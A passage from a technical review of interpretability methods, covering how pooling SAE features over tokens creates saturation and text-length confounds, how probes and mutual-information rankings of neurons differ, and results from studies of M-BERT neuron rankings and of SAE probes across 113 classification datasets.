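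The best pooling can also differ between units in the same system. *CASPER* (2025), a search method for scientific papers, uses the maximum for ordinary words and the sum for research concepts. The reasoning is that one strong mention is enough to make a word relevant, but a concept central to a paper usually recurs throughout it.

Representing a text by its last token relies on the model having gathered the relevant information there. In most current language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token can reflect the whole text. *M3DR* (2025) reports a ranking score of 49.3 with the last token and 35.9 with the mean, in a document-search model based on Gemma 3. Collecting a summary at the last token is useful for search, but in a general language model, the activations at the end of a review may only serve to predict the next word.

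A prompt that ends with a question about the text gives the model such a reason, but the result then depends on the question. Hazenoot and colleagues tried seven prompts for governance on three models. Across the prompts, accuracy varied by 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points with last-token pooling and by 0.6 to 2.4 points with mean pooling.

### How the maximum saturates

The simplest version of the maximum records only whether a unit fires anywhere in the text. If it fires on a share p of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the probability that it fires at least once in n tokens is

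1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This can make a rare unit easier to find. A unit that fires on one token in a thousand fires in 9.5% of 100-token texts, which is often enough to show up in a sample of a few hundred texts.

For more active units, the same formula implies that pooling loses information as texts get longer. A unit that fires on 2% of tokens in one class and 1% in the other fires at least once in 87% and 63% of 100-token texts, respectively, which gives an MI of 0.054 bits if the classes are equally common. In 1,000-token texts, it fires at least once in more than 99.99% of texts in both classes, and the MI falls to about 0.00002 bits. Its pooled firing rates then look like those of a unit shared by all classes, although it still fires on twice as many tokens in one of them.

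Counting the firings has the opposite result, because the gap between the two rates becomes clearer with more tokens:

| Pooling | MI, 100-token texts | MI, 1,000-token texts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum (fires anywhere) | 0.054 bits | 0.00002 bits |
| Mean or sum (number of firings) | 0.12 bits | 0.67 bits |
| Last token, if it is like any other | 0.001 bits | 0.001 bits |

The mean and the sum share a row because they rank texts of equal length identically. A study that averages an SAE feature's activations over each text and then records only whether the result is above zero would get the same values using the sum or the maximum. This is because SAE activations are never negative, so the mean, sum and maximum are either all zero or all positive.

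Raising the firing threshold delays saturation. If only a tenth of the unit's firings in each class exceed the new threshold, its MI in 1,000-token texts returns to about 0.053 bits. Real units often fire in bursts, which also delays saturation, because a unit that always fires in runs of ten tokens saturates roughly as one that fires independently on each token would in texts a tenth as long. Researchers can check for saturation by looking at the pooled firing rates. If these are close to 100% in every class, the maximum provides little information about the class.

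### Length as a confound

The formula also gives a high score to a unit whose firing rate is unrelated to the label. Suppose a unit fires on 1% of tokens in both classes, but the texts are 50 tokens long in one class and 200 in the other. It fires at least once in 39% of the short texts and 87% of the long ones. Its MI with the label is 0.18 bits, more than three times that of the unit whose firing rate differed between classes in 100-token texts.

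The sum makes this worse. The number of firings averages 0.5 in the short texts and 2 in the long ones, and its MI with the label is 0.29 bits.

Taking the mean does not solve the problem. The unit's average share of firing tokens is 1% in both classes, so a ranking by mean difference would give it zero, but the exact mean has an MI of 0.59 bits, the highest of the three. One firing makes up 2% of the tokens in a short text and 0.5% in a long one, so the mean often reveals the text's length. Coarse bins and varied activation sizes would hide some of this, but the means of short texts would still be more spread out than those of long texts, and MI would pick up that difference.

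Summed SAE features are common in research on text classification. *SAE-FiRE* (2025) sums features over earnings-call transcripts of up to 20,000 tokens to predict whether a company's earnings will surprise the market. If companies with bad news held longer calls, the sum of almost any regularly active feature would help predict the surprise.

Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, also summed features to tell machine-written text from human writing. They checked their features against superficial properties of the text and found two that were very sensitive to sentence length. One detected text from the GPT-3.5 family, and the other detected text from the Bloom family. The other superficial properties had little effect on the important features.

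Pooling also complicates their main comparison. A classifier did better on SAE features than on the model's ordinary activations, and Kuznetsov and colleagues attribute this to the SAE separating mixed properties. But they summed the SAE features and averaged the ordinary activations, so the classifier had easier access to text length when it used the SAE features. That could explain some of the improvement.

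The maximum raises a similar question when researchers compare texts from different models. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took each feature's maximum over a document, recorded whether it fired, and looked for features that fired in a larger share of one model's answers. They found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than nine other models, and a language model judge confirmed a difference of 20 percentage points. Longer answers have more room for a clarification, so even a real difference can come partly from length. A feature that fires on 0.2% of tokens fires in 33% of 200-token answers and 70% of 600-token answers.

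Features can also correlate with text length when the researcher does no pooling. *SPARTA* (2025) examined SONAR, a model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers. Over 790 texts, one of those numbers had a correlation of −0.956 with token count, while randomly chosen ones had an average absolute correlation of 0.20. A search on any label related to length would probably rank that number highly.

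Several checks can show whether a score comes from length:

- **Score the token count itself.** If the number of tokens has substantial MI with the label, every pooled score needs a further check.
- **Use windows of equal length.** With 50 tokens from every text, the unit in the example fires in 39% of both classes and its MI falls to zero. Random positions are safer than openings, which may have features of their own. Several windows from one text are not independent, so they should stay on the same side of any split between training and test data.
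- **Match the classes for length.** The researcher keeps only texts that have a counterpart of similar length in the other class. This is impossible if the lengths don't overlap, as with 50 and 200 tokens, and then only windows work.
- **Shuffle labels among texts of similar length.** An ordinary shuffle breaks the link between label and length, so a unit that only tracks length passes the test. A shuffle within narrow length bands preserves the link, and the chance scores then include its effect.
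- **Compare several poolings with the token firing rates.** A unit with a high MI by sum and by maximum, but the same firing rate per token in both classes, probably owes its score to length.

Windows discard evidence along with the confound. The unit that fires on 2% of tokens in one class and 1% in the other scores 0.042 bits in 50-token windows, down from 0.054 bits in 100-token texts.

### French nouns and French verbs

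Using texts of equal length removes one source of error, but pooling also hides which tokens a unit responds to. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for neurons that represent French. The search will select both a neuron that fires only on French nouns and one that fires only on French verbs, because nearly every French text contains nouns and verbs.

Suppose that nouns make up 20% of French tokens and verbs 15%, and that one unit fires on every French noun, another fires on every French verb, and neither fires on other languages. If each token's part of speech were independent of the others, about one 50-token French text in 70,000 would contain no nouns, and about one in 3,400 would contain no verbs. Both units therefore have an MI of practically 1 bit with the label "French", the same as a unit that fires on every French token. This holds for the mean, the sum and the maximum,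 because each is positive for almost all French texts and zero for the others.

Scoring individual tokens separates the three units. With equal numbers of French and other tokens, the French unit still has 1 bit of mutual information, but the noun unit has 0.11 bits and the verb unit 0.08.

Gurnee and colleagues could have avoided pooling by sampling one random token from each text. They point out that this works if a neuron fires on every token of the kind in question, but that a researcher can't know beforehand whether it does. Earlier work on how models recall facts, for example, suggests that neurons matter most on the last token of a name that spans several tokens, and a random token would often miss such a neuron.

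They therefore selected neurons by their average activation over each text, then recorded those neurons' activations on every token. The recordings showed details that a pooled score cannot. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron fires on it only in Go code. Many of the neurons for programming languages are inactive inside comments. The French neuron also fires on French names in texts that are not in French. Gurnee and colleagues consider such exceptions compatible with the neurons' main roles, but more exact names would have to account for them.

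Token scores are better suited to this second step than to the search itself. A unit might fire on exactly one token in each 100-token text of one class, such as the threat in a threatening letter, and never in the other class. Scored by its maximum in each text, it has 1 bit of MI, but scored by token it has only 0.005. A token-level search would rank it far below the noun unit. Token scores can also make the sample seem larger than it is, because 200 texts of 100 tokens contain 20,000 tokens but only 200 independently labelled examples. A shuffle test should therefore reassign the labels of whole texts.

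### Pooled features as classifiers

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team trained linear classifiers to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons, using either SAE features or the model's ordinary activations. They compared using the last token with taking the maximum over the whole prompt. With the maximum, the feature classifiers outperformed those trained on ordinary activations on every set of machine-written prompts. On prompts written by people, the last token worked better.

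Bricken and colleagues weren't sure why, but one possibility they raise is that the maximum gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, because a feature counts if it fires on any token. That gives the classifier more ways to fit quirks of the machine-written training prompts, which also contained confounds unrelated to length. They call both methods lossy and suggest learning how much weight to give each token.

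Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, made a broader comparison on three versions of Gemma 2. Their tasks included detecting toxic text, harmful requests and attempts to get around a model's safety training. They used existing SAEs, reduced each text to one value per feature, and trained a logistic regression on those values.

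The paper refers to one of its variants as "max pooling", but the method does not take a maximum over tokens. According to the appendix, it keeps the N largest feature activations on each token, sets the others to zero, and then sums over tokens. A small example with N = 1 shows the difference:

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on token 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Activation on token 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
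| Ordinary sum | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Ordinary maximum | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Top feature per token, then sum | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Feature C fires on both tokens but disappears because another feature is stronger on each. The procedure therefore discards features that are consistently present but weak, whereas an ordinary maximum would keep them. The results compare one kind of sum with another, so they cannot show whether the sum or the maximum is better.

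Gallifant and colleagues tried N = 20, N = 50 and no filtering. They chose SAEs with about 100 active features per token, so N = 20 removed roughly 80% of the active features and N = 50 removed roughly 50%. They also tested each version with and without binarisation, which sets a feature's sum to 1 if it exceeds 1 and to 0 otherwise.

Without binarisation, keeping 50 features per token worked better than 20. Binarising the filtered sums could lower performance, but binarising the full sums matched the best filtered version. Gallifant and colleagues made binarised full sums their default because they need less computation. Their SAE classifiers reached a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes) above 0.8 overall, and the two larger models averaged above 0.85.

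Binarising the sum at 1 doesn't remove the effect of text length. A feature with an activation of 0.3 on every tenth token has a sum of 0.6 in a 20-token text, which counts as off, and 1.5 in a 50-token text, which counts as on. Gallifant and colleagues say the binary value shows whether a feature was triggered above zero, but their formula requires a total above 1, which several weak activations can reach together. If every nonzero activation is above 1, the two definitions agree and the method reduces to the binary maximum.

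For toxicity in several languages, they also compared the full set of binarised SAE features with two alternatives. They report F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 for the full set, 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on the model's ordinary activations, and 0.75 to 0.80 for the features with the largest mean differences. Their appendix shows much smaller gaps between the full set and the ordinary activations. On the original texts, in a middle layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, the SAE features scored 0.794 and the ordinary activations 0.792. In an earlier layer, the ordinary activations scored higher, at 0.772 compared with 0.759.

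The ordinary activations came from the last token only, whereas the SAE features came from the whole text. Any advantage for the SAE features could therefore come from the pooling. In the Anthropic study, taking the maximum over the prompt improved both activation-based and feature-based classifiers on the machine-written prompts.

Gallifant and colleagues also used the features of a question to predict whether the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter model would answer it correctly. Features from the 2-billion-parameter model predicted this nearly as well as the larger model's own features, and sometimes better. Gallifant and colleagues see this as promising for monitoring large models with small ones, but the small model's features may simply reflect which questions are hard.

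### Combining and reordering the steps

Researchers can use more than one pooling. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), on choosing training data for language models, keeps both the mean and the maximum of each SAE feature. It computes them separately for a problem and its solution, to distinguish features that fire only in the solution from those that fire in the problem. In a unit search, this gives four scores per unit instead of one, so the shuffle test has to take the best of all four to account for the extra chances of a high score.

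Another option is to pool before the SAE. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) averages the model's activations over a stretch of text and trains an SAE on these averages, so each stretch has a single set of features. Variants train the features to predict the neighbouring stretch, either instead of reconstructing the average or in addition to it. Pooling first means that the label and the unit apply to the same piece of text, and fixing the length of the stretches avoids the length confound.

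The order of the two steps matters because an SAE feature fires only when its input is strong enough. Suppose a property has a strength of 5 on one token out of 50 and 0 on the rest, and the feature needs a strength of 1 to fire. An SAE applied to each token will detect the property, and taking the maximum will preserve it. If the researcher averages first, the strength drops to 0.1 and the feature doesn't fire, so no later choice of score can recover the property.

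## Multilingual BERT: a ranking compared with a trained probe

Once every text or word has one value per unit, a researcher can look for the important units by scoring each one separately, as with mutual information (MI), or by training a probe on all the units together and ranking them by how much the probe relies on each. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) compared rankings of both kinds on multilingual BERT (M-BERT), a version of BERT trained on many languages. The classifier used to test a ranking strongly affected how good the ranking looked.

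Scoring neurons one at a time by MI misses a label that can only be predicted from a combination of them. A linear probe can find some of these combinations, but not an exclusive-or, because it only adds up weighted activations. The probe can also miss a neuron with high MI if its average activation is the same in both classes.

### A neuron that carries only noise

Weighting neurons jointly makes a probe more accurate but makes its weights hard to interpret. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the problem for brain recordings, with measurement channels in place of neurons. Its simplest example has one channel with signal plus noise and another with only that same noise.

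Suppose the label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the noise D is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9, independent of Y. Neuron A has activation Y + D, and neuron B has activation D. The label can be determined from A alone only when A is 0 or 10, which happens a tenth of the time. But A − B always equals Y, so a linear probe with weights 1 and −1 predicts the label without error.

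| | Neuron A (label plus noise) | Neuron B (noise only) |
|---|---|---|
| MI with the label | 0.1 bits | 0 bits |
| Mean difference | 1 | 0 |
| Probe weight | 1 | −1 |
| Information added once the other is known | 1 bit | 0.9 bits |

Ranking neurons by the size of their weights puts A and B in a tie. If B's activation were D/10, its weight would be −10 and it would rank first, even though its MI would still be zero. Rescaling both neurons to the same spread prevents this, but the two weights are still almost equal.

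The useless channel can need the larger weight even when scale is not the cause. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the other a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and the classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class. A channel that contains the signal can also get a small weight.

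They correct for this by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, which gives each channel's covariance with the probe's output. In the table's example, A gets 0.25 and B gets 0. Neuroscientists still use this correction, for instance in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*. With two classes and an accurate probe, the corrected weights are nearly proportional to the mean differences, so they also miss any neuron whose average is the same in both classes.

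B may still matter to the model, because a later neuron could subtract B from A as the probe does. Removing B would then destroy the model's access to the label. Ranking by MI misses B entirely. The probe's weight shows that B helps with prediction, but it would be wrong to name B after the label.

### From a probe's errors to mutual information

A probe also provides an estimate of MI, though for all the neurons together and not for each one. Most probes output a probability for every class. Their cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability they gave to the correct class. If R stands for a layer's activations and q for the probe's probabilities, then

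cross-entropy = H(Y|R) + average D(P(Y|R) ‖ q(Y|R)).

The divergence D is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(Y|R), and therefore

I(R;Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applied this bound to M-BERT. For English part-of-speech tags, the label entropy was 3.61 bits and the probe's cross-entropy on test data was 0.23 bits. Apart from sampling error, M-BERT's activations therefore hold at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. Binning could not give such an estimate for hundreds of neurons at once.

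The bound depends on the probabilities a probe assigns as well as its accuracy. Suppose a probe is right on 95% of examples from two equally common classes. If it assigns its chosen class a probability of 95%, the bound is 0.71 bits. If it is overconfident and assigns 99.9%, the larger log loss on its mistakes lowers the bound to 0.50 bits.

Since a better probe gives a tighter bound, Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. This contradicted the common advice to keep probes simple.

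Their framework also has the awkward consequence that the MI between a whole layer and a label may not measure anything specific to M-BERT. A layer's activations are computed from the sentence, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot hold more information about the label than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them, so they hold exactly as much information as the sentence, and the MI depends only on the language.

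In principle the argument also applies to single neurons, since a real-valued activation could differ for every sentence. MI scores for single neurons avoid this problem only because binning and the nearest-neighbour estimator discard fine detail, so a reported score measures the information available at a certain resolution.

Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much M-BERT adds to fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For parts of speech, the estimate was higher for M-BERT than for fastText in only five of 11 languages, by at most 8.8% of the label entropy. For the grammatical relation between two words, it was higher in all 11, by at most about 12%.

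In Turkish, the estimated mutual information with part of speech was 0.13 bits lower for M-BERT than for fastText. The true values cannot be in that order, because M-BERT's activations also identify the word. The estimate was lower because the tag was harder to extract from M-BERT, even with the best of the 50 probes that Pimentel and colleagues trained for each estimate. They conclude that future work should focus on ease of extraction.

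### Information that a probe can use

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accept the mathematics but conclude instead that estimating MI is not the purpose of probing. An encrypted document has the same MI with its topic as the readable version, but someone without the key can use only the readable version. Likewise, a network's processing can be useful because it makes a property easier to extract, even though it adds no information.

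They build on Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), who in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* restrict the predictor to a chosen family V, such as all linear probes. If H_V(Y|R) is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of V can reach, and H_V(Y) the lowest without access to R, the usable information is

I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary MI. If V is a smaller family, computation can increase the usable information. In the coin-toss network, whose label is positive when exactly one coin lands heads, every layer has the full 1 bit of ordinary MI with the label. When V contains only linear probes, the usable information is 0 bits in the first layer, because a linear probe cannot compute an exclusive-or, and 1 bit in the second, where the probe only has to add the two neurons.

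MI computed from whether a single unit fires is also a kind of usable information, for a predictor whose only input is whether that unit fired. Choosing between an MI ranking and a probe therefore partly means choosing a predictor.

Hewitt and colleagues also used the theory to measure what a layer adds to a baseline. They trained one probe on the baseline and the layer together and another on the baseline alone. The difference in their performance is the probe's version of conditional MI. In ELMo, an older language model, they used context-free word vectors as the baseline. Comparing each layer's probe separately with the baseline gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second on parts of speech. When the probes also had the baseline as an input, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, which reduced the gap from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Much of the second layer's apparent deficit was information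 that the word vectors already supplied.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) criticizes both sides because neither ordinary MI nor usable information depends on how much training data the probe has. It instead measures how much a learner reduces cross-entropy after a given number of examples. This reduction can be negative, because with very few examples a learner that has BERT's activations overfits and predicts worse than one that knows only how common each label is. With unlimited data, the measure converges to usable information, or to ordinary MI if the learner's family includes the true distribution.

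The decoder can also be part of the model. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares what a linear probe recovers from a layer with what the model's own output layer recovers. If the probe recovers more, the layer contains information that the model's predictions do not yet fully reflect.

### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had started much of this debate with a different worry: a flexible probe might succeed by learning the task from its training labels, whatever the activations are like. To measure this, they introduced the control task, in which each word type has a random label. They call the gap between real and control accuracy "selectivity", which is unrelated to a neuron's class selectivity. They tested probes for English part-of-speech tags on ELMo's first layer:

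| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden neurons can memorise nearly any labelling. On ELMo's second layer, linear probes are slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4 points) than on the first, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

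Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so a good probe should not be penalised for it. They also find the control task unrealistic because it gives "love" the same tag everywhere, although the word can be a noun or a verb, and because a simple look-up table solves it.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original worry by arguing that a low cross-entropy can come either from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task, because the equation for cross-entropy has a term for each. But the probe's term, the divergence between its predictions and the true probabilities, cannot be negative, so a low cross-entropy on new examples always requires high MI. The equation supports the narrower claim that if all layers hold the same information, any difference in cross-entropy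 between them comes from how closely the probe approximates the true probabilities.

Zhu and Rudzicz also report that selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' information gain "highly agree" on which probes are good, but over more than 10,000 probe settings the rank correlation between the two was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. Correlations were similarly low between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion, so the ranking of probes seems unstable under any of these criteria.

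Random tags don't isolate the probe's contribution completely, either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74% on random tags, although the paper's other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. Any activations that identify a word also contain the information needed to look up its random tag, so the probe's score on random tags depends partly on the model.

Control tasks are still used, sometimes in forms better suited to the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning will make the model succeed when inserted into another run. Success rates differ between earlier and later positions in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position.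 All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An MI ranking has no trained weights that could memorise labels, but a neuron can still score well by firing on a few frequent words. When the labels apply to words, the shuffle test should therefore reassign them by word type, so that every occurrence of a word gets the same new label. The chance scores then include what a neuron gains just by responding to particular words.

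Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, takes a more direct approach and measures how well simple properties of the input predict the label. This is the floor. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input, and the useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg applied this to four well-known probing results. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status had accuracies of 94% to 98%, but a text-only classifier, which used just short character and word sequences from the conversation, reached 92% to 98%. These probes therefore don't show that the model represents these traits, although it may. For probes of whether a statement is true, the text-only classifier reached 97% to 99% on comparisons of numbers, where the wording reveals the answer. When Garg trained it on those comparisons and tested it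 on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to chance, while the published probes reached 97%.

The floor is just as useful for a single unit. If the presence of one word has as much MI with the label as the top-ranked unit does, the unit may only be detecting that word.

### Three rankings and two classifiers

Antverg and Belinkov studied rankings of neurons rather than whole layers. Until then, researchers had usually judged a ranking by training a probe on the top-ranked neurons, often the same kind of probe that had produced the ranking. A good result could therefore come from either the ranking or the probe.

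The experiments used M-BERT and XLM-R, another multilingual model, both with 768 activations per layer for each word. The labels were 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense, number and gender, in Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. Not every language has every attribute. Each configuration combined a language, an attribute and one of three layers, which gave 156 configurations per model.

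They compared three rankings:

- **Linear.** Train a linear classifier on all the neurons and rank them by the average size of their weights.
- **Gaussian.** Fit a multivariate normal distribution to each class, then repeatedly add the neuron that most improves the resulting classifier.
- **Probeless.** Rank the neurons by the absolute difference between their class averages, summed over all pairs of classes.

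The Gaussian method comes from Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*. Once fitted, it can make predictions from any subset of neurons without retraining, which makes a step-by-step search practical. They chose each neuron by the classifier's log-likelihood, the negative of its cross-entropy, so every improvement raises the lower bound on the MI between the label and the chosen neurons. Of the three rankings, this is the closest to MI, but it assumes normally distributed activations and takes into account the neurons already chosen.

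Antverg and Belinkov used each ranking from the top down and from the bottom up, and added a random order. They tested all seven orders with both the linear and the Gaussian classifier, using up to 150 neurons.

In almost half the configurations, the top neurons beat random ones and random ones beat the bottom neurons with either classifier, as expected. The rest fell into two patterns that make the usual test look unreliable. In one, the Gaussian classifier with random or even bottom-ranked neurons was more accurate than the linear classifier with its own top neurons, once there were enough neurons. In the other, the Gaussian classifier did so badly that the linear classifier beat it even when the linear classifier used random or bottom-ranked neurons. Someone who tested each ranking only with its own classifier would have attributed to the ranking a difference that came from the classifier.

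The Gaussian classifier was usually more accurate than the linear one. With ten neurons, it did significantly better for six of the seven orders. But it was less selective on a control task, and Antverg and Belinkov conclude that it memorises words. This would explain why it did especially well on parts of speech, where many examples are common function words such as pronouns. In some configurations it fails because few or no informative neurons have normally distributed activations, and it models other distributions badly.

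Comparing the rankings with the same classifier is fairer. For small sets of neurons, the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. For larger sets, it did better with its own, perhaps because the Gaussian ranking's step-by-step search misses good combinations and neurons that aren't normally distributed. The probeless ranking did decently, but usually worse than the other two.

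### Changing the top neurons

Antverg and Belinkov then set neurons to zero to test whether the model uses the top-ranked ones. In most configurations, they could remove about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without increasing the model's errors. When errors did appear, the model mostly predicted common words or punctuation, and no ranking differed clearly from the others.

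Their other intervention moves the activations from one class towards another. To change the present tense to the past, for example, it adds to each selected neuron

α × (average activation in the past − average activation in the present),

where α is 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the lowest-ranked. They counted a change as successful if the model predicted the same word with a different value of the attribute. Turning "makes" into "made" is a success for tense, but "make" and "prepared" are not.

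In layer 2 of M-BERT, moving the top 50 probeless neurons for Spanish gender successfully changed 37% of predictions and caused errors of any kind in 49%. Setting the same number of neurons to zero gave 0% and 1%.

They ran the test for eight combinations of language and attribute in English, Spanish and French, using three layers of each model. They increased the number of neurons until successes stopped rising appreciably. Averaged over the 24 tests per model, their results are:

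| Ranking | M-BERT: successful changes | M-BERT: neurons moved | XLM-R: successful changes | XLM-R: neurons moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 21% | 93 | 20% | 79 |
| Gaussian | 16% | 91 | 9% | 90 |
| Probeless | 25% | 59 | 20% | 51 |

On M-BERT, the probeless ranking had the most successes in 19 of the 24 tests, and the linear ranking had the most in the other five, including all three for English tense. On XLM-R, probeless led in 11, linear led in eight, and they tied in five. Probeless also did best in most tests on three single-language models. The Gaussian ranking, which had been the best at finding small sets of predictive neurons, came last on both multilingual models.

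Antverg and Belinkov take this as evidence that the probeless ranking tends to select neurons the model uses. But the intervention favours that ranking because it moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class averages, which is what the ranking sorts by. For a given number of neurons, the probeless ranking therefore selects those that will move furthest, and it gives the largest α to the neurons with the largest differences. Its greater effect could come from bigger changes to the activations. Bigger changes would also explain why it caused more unintended errors than the other rankings. A fairer test would move the activations by the same total amount for every ranking.

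None of the three rankings used MI, so the success of the probeless ranking is evidence about mean differences only. In Pythia, mean difference and MI picked single neurons that predicted labels about equally well, but they might not do equally well here because MI ignores the scale of an activation. A neuron with values of 0 and 0.1 in two classes scores as high as one with values of 0 and 10. With α at 8, the intervention would move the first neuron by 0.8 and the second by 80. An MI ranking could therefore do worse than mean difference in this test even if the model depended just as much on the neurons MI picked.

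The problem with the classifiers does apply to MI. A researcher who trains a probe on the top MI neurons and gets high accuracy should also try random and bottom-ranked neurons, and a second kind of probe. A linear probe would undervalue any neuron selected for a relationship the probe cannot compute, while a flexible probe might do well with almost any neurons.

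## Sparse-autoencoder features on 113 datasets

A researcher with labelled examples can build a detector from a few highly ranked units or train a probe on all the activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 113 yes-or-no tasks and found no consistent advantage for them. An advantage was plausible because, if each feature stands for something meaningful, a detector that uses only a few of them should need fewer examples and pick up fewer accidental patterns.

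The tasks included detecting the phrase "living room", telling spam from ordinary messages, and predicting whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. Most of the results come from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and the main ones were replicated on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues ranked the SAE features by absolute mean difference on the text's last token, kept the top 16 or the top 128, and trained a logistic regression on them. They used three SAEs, with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million features, which gave six SAE probes per task. The five baselines, which used the model's full activations, were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

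Kantamneni and colleagues ranked features by mean difference, not mutual information (MI). Mean difference favours features with large activations, a weakness that Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, acknowledge in their own SAE probes. They report that Kantamneni and colleagues got better results with a scale-corrected score when keeping fewer than 32 features, but that the uncorrected score was good enough for larger sets. The 16-feature probes may therefore understate what SAE features can do, but the 128-feature probes probably don't.

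### Adding SAE probes to the options

Kantamneni and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For each task, they picked the baseline with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. Then they added the SAE probes to the options, picked again by validation AUC, and recorded the test AUC of that pick. The difference between the two test AUCs is what a practitioner gains from having SAE probes available. They call this method the "quiver of arrows".

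An SAE probe could be useful even if it scores worse than a baseline on average. Suppose the baseline has an AUC of 0.90 on each of ten tasks, and the SAE probe has 0.85 on eight of them and 0.97 on the other two. The SAE probe's average is lower, 0.874 to 0.90. But a practitioner who can tell from validation data which probe is better for each task would average 0.914 by using both.

Choosing the best SAE probe by its test score would create the opposite error. If three SAE probes and one baseline are equally good and their scores differ only by independent noise, the highest-scoring of the three beats the baseline on 75% of tasks. The quiver method avoids this because it doesn't use the test data to choose a probe.

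With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the quiver method, which uses validation data to choose a probe for each task, chose an SAE probe for only 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test AUC. This can happen when a probe does well on the validation data by luck and replaces a better one, and Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that offering several SAE probes increases this risk. The best SAE probe also lost to the best baseline in a direct comparison, so the quiver method isn't the reason for the negative result.

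### Four harder conditions

An SAE loses some of the information in the activations, so Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to do worse when training data was plentiful. They hoped for an advantage where an ordinary probe has trouble learning the right pattern:

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | No average gain |
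| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver | No average gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
| Shifted inputs | Translated or otherwise altered test texts, on eight tasks | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

Kantamneni and colleagues used direct comparisons for the last two conditions because validation data with wrong labels, or without the shift, cannot show which method will do best on the test set. With very few training examples, many methods had a perfect validation score, and they broke these ties in favour of SAE probes, but the SAE probes still brought no gain.

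Kantamneni and Engels had earlier reached a more positive conclusion in a post originally titled *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*. On about 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of comparisons across training sizes. With fewer than 34 examples, they won 35% of comparisons, so they still lost or tied most of the time when data was scarce. With 30% of the labels flipped, they won on more than 40% of datasets. Kantamneni and Engels later added a notice that the full study's results were "substantially more negative".

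When data was scarce, extra negative examples helped more reliably. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam from one to ten positive examples. Using 1,750 negatives instead of a balanced set raised the AUC of their five best probes by an average of 0.045.

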